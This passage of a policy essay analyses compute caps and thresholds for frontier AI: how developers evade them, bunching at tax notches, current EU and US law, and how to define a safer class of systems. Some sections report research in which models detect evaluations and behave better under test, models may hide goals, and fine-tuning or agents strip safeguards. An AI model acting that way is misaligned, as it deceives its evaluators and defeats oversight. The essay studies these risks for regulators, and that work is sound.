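In September 2024, a few months after both papers appeared, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and performs better with more computing time per question. Other leading developers soon copied the approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it had almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

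Developers used to spend about 99 percent of their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share for later stages at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because the later stages used so little, but that advice now looks out of date.

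The research institute Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. OpenAI appears to have put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute produced larger improvements. Under a compute cap, GPT-5 would have needed fewer permits than GPT-4.5 despite being the better model. Epoch expected training compute to grow again in later models as developers ran out of easy gains.

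Developers can also make up for less training compute by using more compute at inference, when the model runs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter model matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, after researchers had it generate many attempts at an answer and combine them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty on inference. A cap on training compute alone would therefore encourage developers to train smaller models and run them for longer.

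Distillation is another way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its answers to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as good. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a page by the law firm Fenwick, describes how the student might stay below 10^25 FLOP, although EU regulators could still classify it by other criteria. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, takes even less compute, typically under 1 percent of the amount used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

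A national cap can handle distillation better than a threshold can, at least within its borders, because training the teacher model also requires permits. If the teacher is a foreign model or one that anybody can download, the student's developer gets most of the benefit of that training without paying for it.

Training compute is still a reasonable guide to which developers are near the front at a given moment. Developers with large clusters can use the same efficient methods as everyone else, so this year's largest models will usually remain ahead of this year's small ones. But compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model of a fixed size will be in three years.

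### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather use characteristics of the company to decide who is regulated. The rules might apply to any company whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount, which would probably cover five to ten companies in the United States. Banking and insurance law already works this way, partly because financial products change faster than legislators can describe them.

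A regulator who sets a compute threshold must decide what counts toward it. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, the repeated work could be counted once or twice. The regulator must also decide whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release or a small model whose design a large model discovered. A regulator can settle any of these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would press for rules that kept their models below the threshold.

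An entity-based rule (one that applies to companies rather than models) avoids most of those questions. It also covers dangers that aren't tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a leak of secret training methods. Its weakness is that it can miss a small company with a dangerous idea. The measure of company size also matters. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers would fall below a revenue threshold but not a spending threshold.

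Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose a cap, but their approach would help someone designing one. If permits depend on a company's total compute for the year, including research runs, failed runs and inference, the company gains nothing by moving work from training to later stages. But the cap would have to be much larger, and it would also restrict ordinary commercial use. For example, a company running a chatbot for schoolchildren would need permits for every conversation.

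### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer can do nine times as much with the same compute, so the fictional country's cap of 100 units would allow what 900 units allow today. To allow only what 100 units allow today, the regulator would have to cut the cap to about 11 units.

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ considerably. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every 8 months, or about 2.8 times a year. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in early 2025 that the gain had reached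 about 4 times a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What 100 units can do after two years, in today's units | Cap that would keep this at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 290 | 35 |
| 3 times | 900 | 11 |
| 4 times | 1,600 | 6 |
| 5.3 times | 2,800 | 4 |

If a regulator assumed the lowest rate and the highest turned out to be correct, the cap would be almost ten times too loose after two years. The studies by OpenAI and by Ho also leave out most of the gains from using compute at inference, so they may understate the problem.

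Regulation might speed this up. The Hyperdimensional commentary *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give companies one more reason to find methods that use less compute. Permits at $50 million a unit would be a far stronger reason than avoiding paperwork.

Heim and Koessler see reasons to raise compute thresholds over time, not only to lower them. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at defending itself. More developers can also reach a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. They cite evidence that the compute available per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. Together with threefold efficiency gains, this would cut the cost of matching a $70 million training run to about $4 million in two years. Raising the threshold would then let universities and start-ups build what only the largest companies could build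 before, whereas lowering it would make them subject to it.

### A limit or a charge

Instead of capping compute, a government could charge for each unit and let developers decide how much to use. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares the two approaches. If the regulator knew exactly what the activity was worth to companies, a charge and a cap could produce the same result. In practice regulators have to guess, so the better tool depends on whether a wrong charge or a wrong cap would do more harm.

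Under a cap, a wrong guess shows up in the price. If compute turns out to be unexpectedly valuable, the total stays fixed and permits become expensive. Under a charge, the price stays fixed and companies use more compute than the regulator expected. Weitzman showed that the expected advantage of a charge is approximately

advantage = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

where σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about what compute is worth, c is how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as developers use more, and b is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises. A charge is better when c is larger than b. When b is larger, a cap is better.

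Suppose that in the fictional country the value of an extra unit falls by $1 million with each unit used, and the regulator's guess at that value is typically wrong by $10 million. If every unit does the same harm (b is zero), a charge does better by an expected $50 million a year. If each unit does $3 million more harm than the last, the cap does better by an expected $100 million a year.

A cap therefore suits a danger that gets rapidly worse beyond some total. This could happen if government testers can examine only 20 large models a year and the 21st is released unexamined. A cap is less suitable if harm grows in proportion to compute, as in the risk arithmetic of the first section. Weitzman's formula also assumes fairly small errors around a sensible target, so it can't be used to decide how to treat a small chance of human extinction.

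Governments can combine a cap with a fixed price for exceeding it. For example, a regulator could cap compute at 100 units but sell extra permits to anyone for $80 million each. This protects developers if the cap proves far too tight, but it lets total compute rise above the cap when compute is most valuable.

### Notches and slopes

A notch is a threshold at which the total cost of compliance jumps. Suppose a duty that costs $30 million applies to any model trained with 10 units of compute or more, and each extra unit is worth $20 million to the developer after all other costs. A developer that wanted 11 units would gain $20 million by going past the threshold but pay $30 million for the duty, so it stops just below 10. A developer that wanted 12 units would gain $40 million, so it still uses 12. The gain equals the cost of the duty at 11.5 units, so developers that wanted between 10 and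 11.5 units all stop just below 10.

Economists call this clustering "bunching". A regulator would see many models of 9.9 units and none between 10 and 11.5. If the duty is to run safety tests, the developers at 9.9 units run none, although their models are nearly as powerful as the ones that must be tested.

A slope removes the jump by charging for each unit above the threshold. At $5 million for each unit above 10, a developer that wanted 11 units would pay $5 million to gain $20 million, so it would go ahead. One that wanted 16 units would pay $30 million, the same as under the notch. A steep enough slope can still produce bunching. At $25 million a unit, no developer in this example would go past 10.

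#### Cars

The American Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars has notches of this kind. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4, so a difference of 0.1 miles per gallon adds $900. If the tax rose smoothly over the same range, that difference would add about $90.

*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) examined how car makers responded. It found a statistically significant surplus of taxed models with fuel ratings just on the lower-tax side of the notches. Models with high sales were more likely to be there, which makes sense because the saving applies to every car sold. The paper also studied a Canadian programme of taxes and rebates that surprised the industry in March 2007. Companies had already designed their 2007 models but could still alter the 2008 and 2009 models, and they adjusted cars close to a threshold.

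These adjustments saved some fuel, but Sallee and Slemrod calculated that they made society worse off overall, because manufacturers were paying for engineering that changed a car's fuel economy by tenths of a mile per gallon while ignoring better opportunities elsewhere. The same study describes cruder responses, such as when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks and manufacturers offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats.

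The tax covered only 77 of 1,248 vehicle configurations in 2008, mostly expensive cars with low sales, so it applied to a small part of the car market. Still, the case suggests that companies will make very precise adjustments to qualify for a lower tax, even when the jump in tax at the threshold is small relative to the product's price.

#### Soft drinks

Britain's levy on soft drinks, which began in April 2018, had a better outcome. Manufacturers and importers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 18 pence a litre on those with at least 5 but less than 8 grams, and 24 pence a litre on those with 8 grams or more. The lower rate has since risen to 19.4 pence, according to Scottish Local Retailer's *Soft Drinks sugar tax to be extended*.

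*Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues, 2020) analysed 209,637 observations of drinks on supermarket websites from September 2015 to February 2019. By the end of that period, the share of drinks above the 5-gram sugar threshold was 33.8 percentage points lower than the trend before the levy's announcement implied. The share hardly changed among exempt fruit juices and milk drinks, which makes a cause other than the levy less likely.

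That study counted products rather than sales, but other evidence supports its finding. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025) cites research that average sugar content fell from 4.4 to 2.9 grams per 100 millilitres between 2015 and 2018, and that the total sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 30 percent. It also cites a fall from 5.7 to 2.2 grams by 2019 and gives this as 43.7 percent. That fall would be 61 percent, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

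Households also changed what they bought. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* found that a year after the levy started, purchases of drinks in the lower taxed band were 85.8 percent below the level expected without it, and purchases in the highest band were 37.8 percent below. A notch would produce roughly this pattern, since a manufacturer can get a 6-gram drink below the threshold with a small recipe change, while a 10-gram drink needs a new recipe.

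Drinks with 4.5 to 4.9 grams of sugar, just below the taxed level, now make up about 11 percent of soft drink sales. The government will lower the threshold to 4.5 grams on January 1, 2028. It had proposed 4 grams, but manufacturers complained that it was changing the rules after they had reformulated. A 4.9-gram drink will need about 10 percent less sugar to stay untaxed, and the government assumes that manufacturers will make the necessary cuts to drinks accounting for 65 percent of the newly covered sales. It has given companies more than two years' notice and promised no further changes during this Parliament.

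Bunching was useful here because sugar is the harmful ingredient, so a drink with 4.9 grams is less harmful than the same drink with 7. But a model that needs less compute because its developer found a more efficient method may be just as dangerous as before. The drinks levy is therefore good evidence that companies respond to thresholds, but weaker evidence that their response would make AI safer.

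#### Chips for China

Nvidia has designed chips to fit successive American export limits. The October 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high processing performance with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which kept the processing performance of its A100 but had connections a third slower. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test and set limits based on total processing performance and performance per area of silicon. Nvidia then made the H20, whose total processing performance score of 2,368 was just below one of the thresholds, 2,400. The H20 also had more memory than the banned H100. Memory is useful for running models, and the limits didn't cover it.

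Customers can also get around a limit on each chip by connecting many less powerful ones. In October 2025 the government was reportedly considering sales of a planned Nvidia chip, the B30A, with half the performance of the company's best chip at about half the price. IFP calculated that the B30A exceeded the existing limits more than 18 times over, and that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training cluster by buying more of them, at about 20 percent higher cost. A limit set at the B30A's performance would therefore have raised the cost of training only slightly.

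### Splitting a training run

Developers could divide their work in a similar way. A company that wanted 18 units in the example above might train two models of 9 units each and combine their answers. It might have one subsidiary train a model to 9 units and another continue training it. Or it might build several specialised models, each too small to count, that hand tasks to one another.

A cap that charges from the first unit doesn't reward splitting a run, since two runs of 9 units need the same 18 permits as one run of 18. But a real regime would need a minimum size, or every student project would need a fraction of a permit. If runs below one unit were exempt, going from 0.99 units to 1.01 would raise the permit cost from zero to about $50 million, a larger jump than the $30 million duty.

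The regulator could reduce the jump by requiring permits only for compute above one unit, so that the run of 1.01 units would need only a hundredth of a permit. But developers would then have a reason to split their runs again, because ten runs of one unit would need no permits. It would probably be better to exempt one unit a year for each developer, counted across all its runs, and to treat companies under common ownership as a single developer. This would still miss independent companies that each train part of a system, and companies could also misreport their compute.

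### Thresholds in current law

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, but they differ in what else they count and who can change the thresholds.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

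Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company could therefore use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10^25 without taking on those duties. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so the rule usually doesn't apply to it, even when a small amount of fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards.

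California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which covers the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results). Its heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold New York's RAISE Act uses. Combining compute with revenue spares small companies, but it also lets a new company with little revenue train a very large model and avoid the heavier duties.

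The EU can revise its threshold most easily. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament and the member states can block. The AI Act lists improvements in algorithms as a reason for changing the threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's numbers are also set in statute, so lawmakers can change them by amending it.

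These thresholds could soon cover many more models. If current trends continue, roughly 165 models (plausibly about 100 to 300) will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and about 80 will exceed 10^26. That may be manageable under a disclosure law, but a regulator that had to examine each model before issuing permits would need a much larger staff.

### Making the thresholds harder to game

A designer can make the jump at each threshold smaller. Permits already do this for compute above the exempt amount, since each extra unit requires one more permit. Fixed duties are harder to spread out because half a safety test is of little use, but a regulator could require a cheap screening test at 5 units and more thorough testing at 10 and 20. Using many steps has limits, though, because manufacturers also bunched at the steps in the Gas Guzzler Tax. Sallee and Slemrod acknowledge that notches are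 simple to administer and easy to notice, and a developer that barely crosses a clear line at least knows what it must do.

Using several criteria can catch models that one would miss, provided that meeting any one of them is enough. Under a rule like California's for large developers, which requires both high compute and high revenue, a developer can avoid coverage by staying below either threshold. If a rule instead covered any model that exceeded 10 units of compute or matched the abilities of the previous year's best models, a developer that matched those models with less compute would still be covered. The abilities test would cause its own disputes, and some permits would be required only after training, when a refusal would waste everything the developer had spent. Hooker similarly recommends an index that combines several measures instead of relying on compute alone.

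The thresholds also need to change over time. Hooker suggests tying them to a percentile of the models released each year, so that they adjust without new legislation. Another option is to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which on current projections would apply to about 14 to 16 models at a time. Both approaches keep the regulator's workload steady, but they suit duties better than caps, because developers could raise their own limit by training larger models. Under the second approach, a tenfold increase in the largest run would raise the threshold tenfold.

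A cap could instead follow a published schedule. If efficiency tripled each year, the fictional country would have to lower its cap from 100 units to 33 after one year and 11 after two just to keep it from loosening. Developers would have time to plan, but they would fight such steep cuts, and the schedule would be too strict if progress were slower than assumed. More realistically, the regulator could set cuts for a year or two and check every few months whether the assumed rate still held.

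*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure a threshold uses as well as change the threshold's value. The power to replace the measure may be more important, because if developers moved most of their compute from training to inference, a lower limit on training compute would restrict only the part they no longer needed.

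## Defining the safer class and testing who belongs in it

A safer class has to be defined by how dangerous AI systems are, but compute thresholds sort them by size. If the definition is loose, developers will seek the discount for systems that aren't safer.

Regulators have six main candidates for the safer class, and none does well on all four of the criteria that help to judge them: whether the candidate is less risky in use, whether an outsider can verify that, how easily somebody could convert it into something risky, and whether developers would build it instead of risky systems or in addition to them.

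| Candidate | Less risky in use? | Can an outsider verify it? | How hard is conversion? | Does it replace risky systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems | Often, but not in fields such as virology | Partly, with expert help | Easy, by connecting a general agent | Sometimes |
| Systems that don't act autonomously | Probably for loss of control, not for misuse | Only by inspecting training and surrounding software | Easy, with a program that carries out the answers | Only if customers accept them instead of agents |
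| Systems with quantitative guarantees | Yes, if the assumptions hold | In principle, but the methods are immature | Depends on which changes the guarantee covers | Yes, if developers can build useful ones |
| Hardware that can't train large models | Yes for training, less so for running models | Fairly well, by testing chips | Hard if the limit is physical, easier if someone holds a key | Yes, for buyers who don't need to train |
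| Compute spent on safety research | Not always | Poorly, unless the work is public | Very easy, since many results also improve capability | No, it mostly adds |
| Defensive applications | Depends on the user | Poorly, apart from a few functions such as screening | Very easy, since a new user may be enough | Mostly adds |

### Narrow systems

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is the standard example of a narrow system. Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) classifies it as strong in intelligence but not in generality or autonomy. Under the institute's proposed standards, which use the same three traits as Aguirre's tiers, the developer of a system like this would need a safety audit before releasing it but would not need permission to train it.

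Narrowness limits how many kinds of harm a system can do, but not how bad they are. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology and rated 13 Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they needed a closer look. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity. The assessment selected advanced tools, so the proportion of Red tools among all biological tools is probably lower. But a rule that only counted traits would probably put a Red tool in the same tier as AlphaFold.

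Narrow and general systems may also be dangerous in different ways. At a meeting summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some experts emphasised that general models give more people the knowledge to misuse biology. Others focused on specialised tools, which may make sophisticated attackers more capable. A discount for narrow tools could therefore reduce the number of capable attackers while making the most skilled ones more dangerous.

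The main disagreement is over whether narrow systems can replace general ones. The Future of Life Institute argues that tools built for specific problems could deliver almost all the benefits people expect from general AI. If so, developers could give up most general systems and lose little. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that one way to make a narrow system is to distil it from a general one, which somebody has to train first.

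### Systems that don't act autonomously

The same paper proposes Scientist AI, a system that would answer questions without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world). They say removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control of the agent. A chess program, for example, has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and it is meant to have no preference about what happens.

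Two features of its training are supposed to achieve this. First, the training data presents a sentence from a website as something somebody claimed, rather than as a fact. The system then learns to explain why people write what they write, instead of imitating them and perhaps picking up their drives. Second, training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. If it forecasts that a candidate will win, and the forecast itself wins her the election, the system gets no reward for that influence.

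Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. Their main result is a limit on the probability:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

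Those numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure the real ones. It argues that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many false but mutually consistent answers to safety questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. It also argues that C should be small because nothing in the training favours harmful outcomes. A sceptic could accept the formula and still doubt both estimates.

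The argument also covers only one danger, that the predictor develops hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that use the predictor as a component. The paper lists what converting the training data must achieve but doesn't supply a finished algorithm, so regulators don't yet have a complete system to certify.

Conversion into an agent is a serious problem. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and have another program carry out the answers. They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer and block any that seem too likely to cause harm. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, reports in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is now researching agentic extensions itself, with separate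 code that outsiders can audit.

Regulators would therefore have to classify the whole product, including the software around the model. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents. An agent's level depends on how broad its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can access. The same predictor could have a low level in a research laboratory and a high one inside a trading program.

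Critics doubt that a system of this kind could compete. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that scientists need to act to learn what causes what, so a system that can't experiment will fall behind those that can. It adds that the system's answer to how to cure cancer might include building an agent to do it. One commenter replied that simple assumptions, such as causes coming before effects, would help the system work out causes from existing data. Bengio and colleagues think the system's predictions can be used to design experiments without an agent.

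If the critics are right, Scientist AI couldn't substitute for agents, and the discount would have little effect. LawZero also wants to use Scientist AI to monitor the most advanced AI agents. That might make the agents safer, but customers would buy Scientist AI in addition to an agent.

### Guarantees and restricted chips

A class of systems with quantitative guarantees would be defined directly by how much risk they pose. Under the Future of Life Institute's standards, the developer of a system strong in two of the three traits would have to calculate an upper limit on the risk of major harm. National authorities would approve the system only if that limit was low enough. A system strong in all three would need formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. That specification would have to include resistance to malicious use and a kill switch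 that nobody can remove.

The institute expects AI to make such proofs practical by writing programs that computers can verify, to be used in place of neural networks, which nobody can verify. But a proof covers only the properties in the specification. According to Bengio and colleagues, it seems impossible to formally define the difference between right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Researchers may be able to prove that a system will shut down on command well before they can prove that it will never help a criminal.

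Hardware is easier to define. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, describes several ways to build limits into chips. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit cluster size. It could stop after a licensed amount of computation until somebody renews the license. It could also produce a cryptographic record of the compute, code and data used in a training run.

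Such chips differ from Plan A's redesigned consumer chips, which couldn't train AI at all. Whoever controls the approved list or issues the licences could lift the limits quickly, so regulators would need to control the keys as well as test the chips. A restricted chip might still run a dangerous model trained elsewhere. Aguirre argues that the oversight wouldn't need direct access to a company's data or models.

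### Safety research and defensive uses

Safety research is an activity rather than a type of system, and it may involve dangerous models. A team that studies deception, for example, might need to train a deceptive model. Safety research also overlaps with capability research. Work on scalable oversight seeks ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't check themselves, and its supporters consider it essential for controlling systems more capable than people. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways to make models better at answering questions.

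Defensive tools can also help attackers. A vaccine designer and an attacker might both want to know which mutations help a virus evade immunity. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, suggests giving trusted users access for defensive work before opening the tools to others. This could work while a company controls access, but it only limits who uses the tool and doesn't make the tool itself safer.

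The same brief treats many defensive and analytical tools, such as those for quality control, as a lesser concern. Some functions are hard to turn into a weapon, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, although an attacker might use the screening software to look for gaps. A regulator would do better to list functions such as screening than to accept any product that its developer calls defensive.

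### Rewarding safety scores

A regulator could reward any model that does well on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) instead of choosing among these categories. Ren and colleagues investigated whether benchmark scores measure safety or only general ability.

They first scored the capability of 26 chat models using 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and reasoning. Each score was a weighted sum of the model's results, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component). The scores accounted for about 71 percent of that variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100 percent would mean they were reversed. Anything below 40 percent counted as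 low. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college-entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 percent.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
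| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability and training compute. They call it safetywashing when a developer presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

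If the fictional country gave the half weight to models with high TruthfulQA scores, most of the discount would go to the most capable models. Their developers would have reached those scores anyway, so the country would get no extra safety. The WMDP biosecurity test would have the opposite problem, because weak models would qualify automatically by doing poorly on questions about most subjects, including weapons. That might be acceptable in a safer class, but the benchmark is more useful for showing whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a capable model.

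A regulator could compare each model with others of similar ability. Suppose a large model scores 80 on a truthfulness test where models like it usually score 82, and a small model scores 60 where the usual score is 50. Despite its lower score, the small model did better than its capability would predict. However, developers could then benefit from doing badly on capability tests, because that would lower the score the regulator expected. Ren and colleagues prefer safety benchmarks designed to be unrelated to capability, and they want the correlation with capability reported for every new benchmark.

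The study is a limited guide to policy because its models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark has nothing to do with safety, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer. But the study's warning about misuse has already proved justified. Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that part only to check ordinary question-answering.

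### Models that recognise a test

Benchmark results are also less useful if a model behaves differently during testing. Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which models could detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. In 2026, researchers at LawZero raised the possibility that a model might also distinguish training from ordinary use, because developers may disturb its internal calculations differently at each stage.

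A model might behave better in tests because it has a hidden plan, or simply because it has learned to be more careful with questions that look like test questions. Either way, it could pass and then behave worse with customers. This problem matters much less for chips. It is most serious for general agents, because a test can't reproduce everything they may encounter.

In their proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues warn that a system's answers may not reveal whether it has goals of its own, so an inspector would learn more from how the developer trained it. But the inspector would need complete training records, and a company that wanted the discount for safer systems would have a reason to leave out anything that might disqualify its own.

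### Lists, tests, design features and certificates

A regulator could define the safer class by publishing a list of systems that qualify, as European law does with biofuel ingredients. Developers would know whether their systems qualified, but the list would soon be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Almost as many appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years, and assessors examined only 57 in detail, about 5 percent. RAND is building an observatory that would find new tools automatically and refer the most worrying to experts. It would be safest to treat any unlisted system as ordinary.

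Tests can catch dangers that a list misses, but in biology a realistic test may itself be dangerous. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* notes that designing a new virus with a tool and then measuring its virulence would be too risky and expensive. It recommends that governments regularly search the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous abilities in existing tools.

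Design features, such as having no access to outside tools, suit a cap because a developer can describe them before training, when it applies for permits. But a system can be harmful even if its design looks harmless. For example, a tool that can't act by itself could still be Red.

Certification covers both the system and the company. The developer submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a particular use, and outside auditors examine it. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider arrangement that includes independent verification and controls on how people operate the system. Certification is the most flexible method and probably the most expensive. Self-assessment is cheaper, but RAND says its planned risk calculator for toolmakers won't function as a safety certificate.

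A workable scheme would probably combine these methods. The developer could get a provisional discount based on the design, but would need a certificate before release. If the finished model failed, the developer would have to buy the missing permits. A list could exclude especially dangerous functions from the start.

### Who has to prove it

The evidence will often be inconclusive, so the rules must specify whether a model gets the half weight in that case. Wrongly denying it to a 10-unit model makes the developer pay an extra $250 million, while wrongly granting it lets the developer use 10 units of risky compute with 5 permits.

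In ordinary negligence law, the injured person must prove that someone's lack of reasonable care caused the harm. Interface explains that courts and legislators sometimes shift or ease this burden when fault is technically hard to prove. It expects AI agents to make proof harder because many companies may contribute to one agent and even experts may be unable to explain its actions. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous would face the same problems and have less information than the developer.

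It makes sense for the developer to carry the burden of showing that a system belongs in the safer class, as Aguirre proposes for his safe harbours from strict liability, because the developer has the records and is asking for a benefit. But this favours companies that can afford lawyers and testing teams. A university with a harmless model of crystal structures might pay the full price because it couldn't afford a safety case. A short list of approved low-risk uses would help such developers, provided they didn't later change what the model could do.

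### When a research model gains tools

Suppose a laboratory in the fictional country uses 2 units of compute to train a model that predicts how changes to a protein affect its stability. The model can't browse the web, run programs or order materials. Assessors find nothing dangerous, so the laboratory needs 1 permit instead of 2 and saves $50 million.

A year later, a software company connects the model to a general AI agent. The agent proposes a change to a protein, gets a prediction from the model, revises the design and tries again. Neither company has done any further training, so a rule like the EU's, which depends on the compute used to modify a model, would not cover the change.

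The combination may be much more dangerous than the laboratory's model alone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents can reduce the expertise needed to use biological tools and may bypass the tools' safeguards. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested general AI models on biological design tasks with and without specialised tools. The overall risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 when the models could use tools over several rounds. Claude Fable 5's score rose by 0.47, while the scores of two other models fell very slightly. The tools helped much less when they didn't measure the property the model was trying to improve.

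Because the effect varies so much, connecting an agent should trigger a new assessment rather than automatic expulsion from the safer class. The certificate could specify which tools and agents the model may work with. Any other connection would suspend the discount until assessors had tested the combination, and the companies would again bear the burden of proof.

If the combination failed, somebody would have to buy the missing permit. By then its price might have risen from $50 million to $80 million, more than the laboratory originally saved. Interface's principle that responsibility should follow control suggests that the laboratory should pay if it sold access for use with agents, and that the software company should pay if it made the connection without permission.

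This wouldn't work if the laboratory had published the model, since it couldn't stop people from using copies. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 61.5 percent of the biological tools that assessors classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A regulator could classify an open model from the start by the most dangerous system others could cheaply build with it. That would be safer, but it would deny the discount to many academic models whose openness helps other researchers.

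Reclassification would also affect the national cap. In the first section's example, 60 ordinary units and 80 safer units, which count at half weight, filled a cap of 100. If 20 of the safer units were reclassified as ordinary, the same systems would need 110 permits. The country could subtract the extra 10 from the next year's cap or hold back some permits each year to cover reclassifications.

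## Choosing between exemptions, reserved shares and multipliers

After deciding which systems belong in the safer class, a regulator must decide what advantage to give them. The half weight in the fictional country is one option. The alternatives differ mainly in how much ordinary compute developers must give up for each unit of safer compute, which in some cases is none.

### What each device allows

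Under a full exemption, safer compute needs no permits, so developers in the fictional country can use 100 units of ordinary compute and any amount of safer compute. A company that switches to a safer model frees some permits, but other developers will buy them as long as permits are scarce. Ordinary compute therefore stays at 100 units unless so many developers switch that some permits go unsold. Any risk from the safer systems adds to the risk from ordinary compute.

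A reserved share sets aside 20 of the 100 permits for the safer class. This limits ordinary compute to 80 units, even if nobody wants the reserved permits.

With a counting weight w, the rule is

x + w × y ≤ 100

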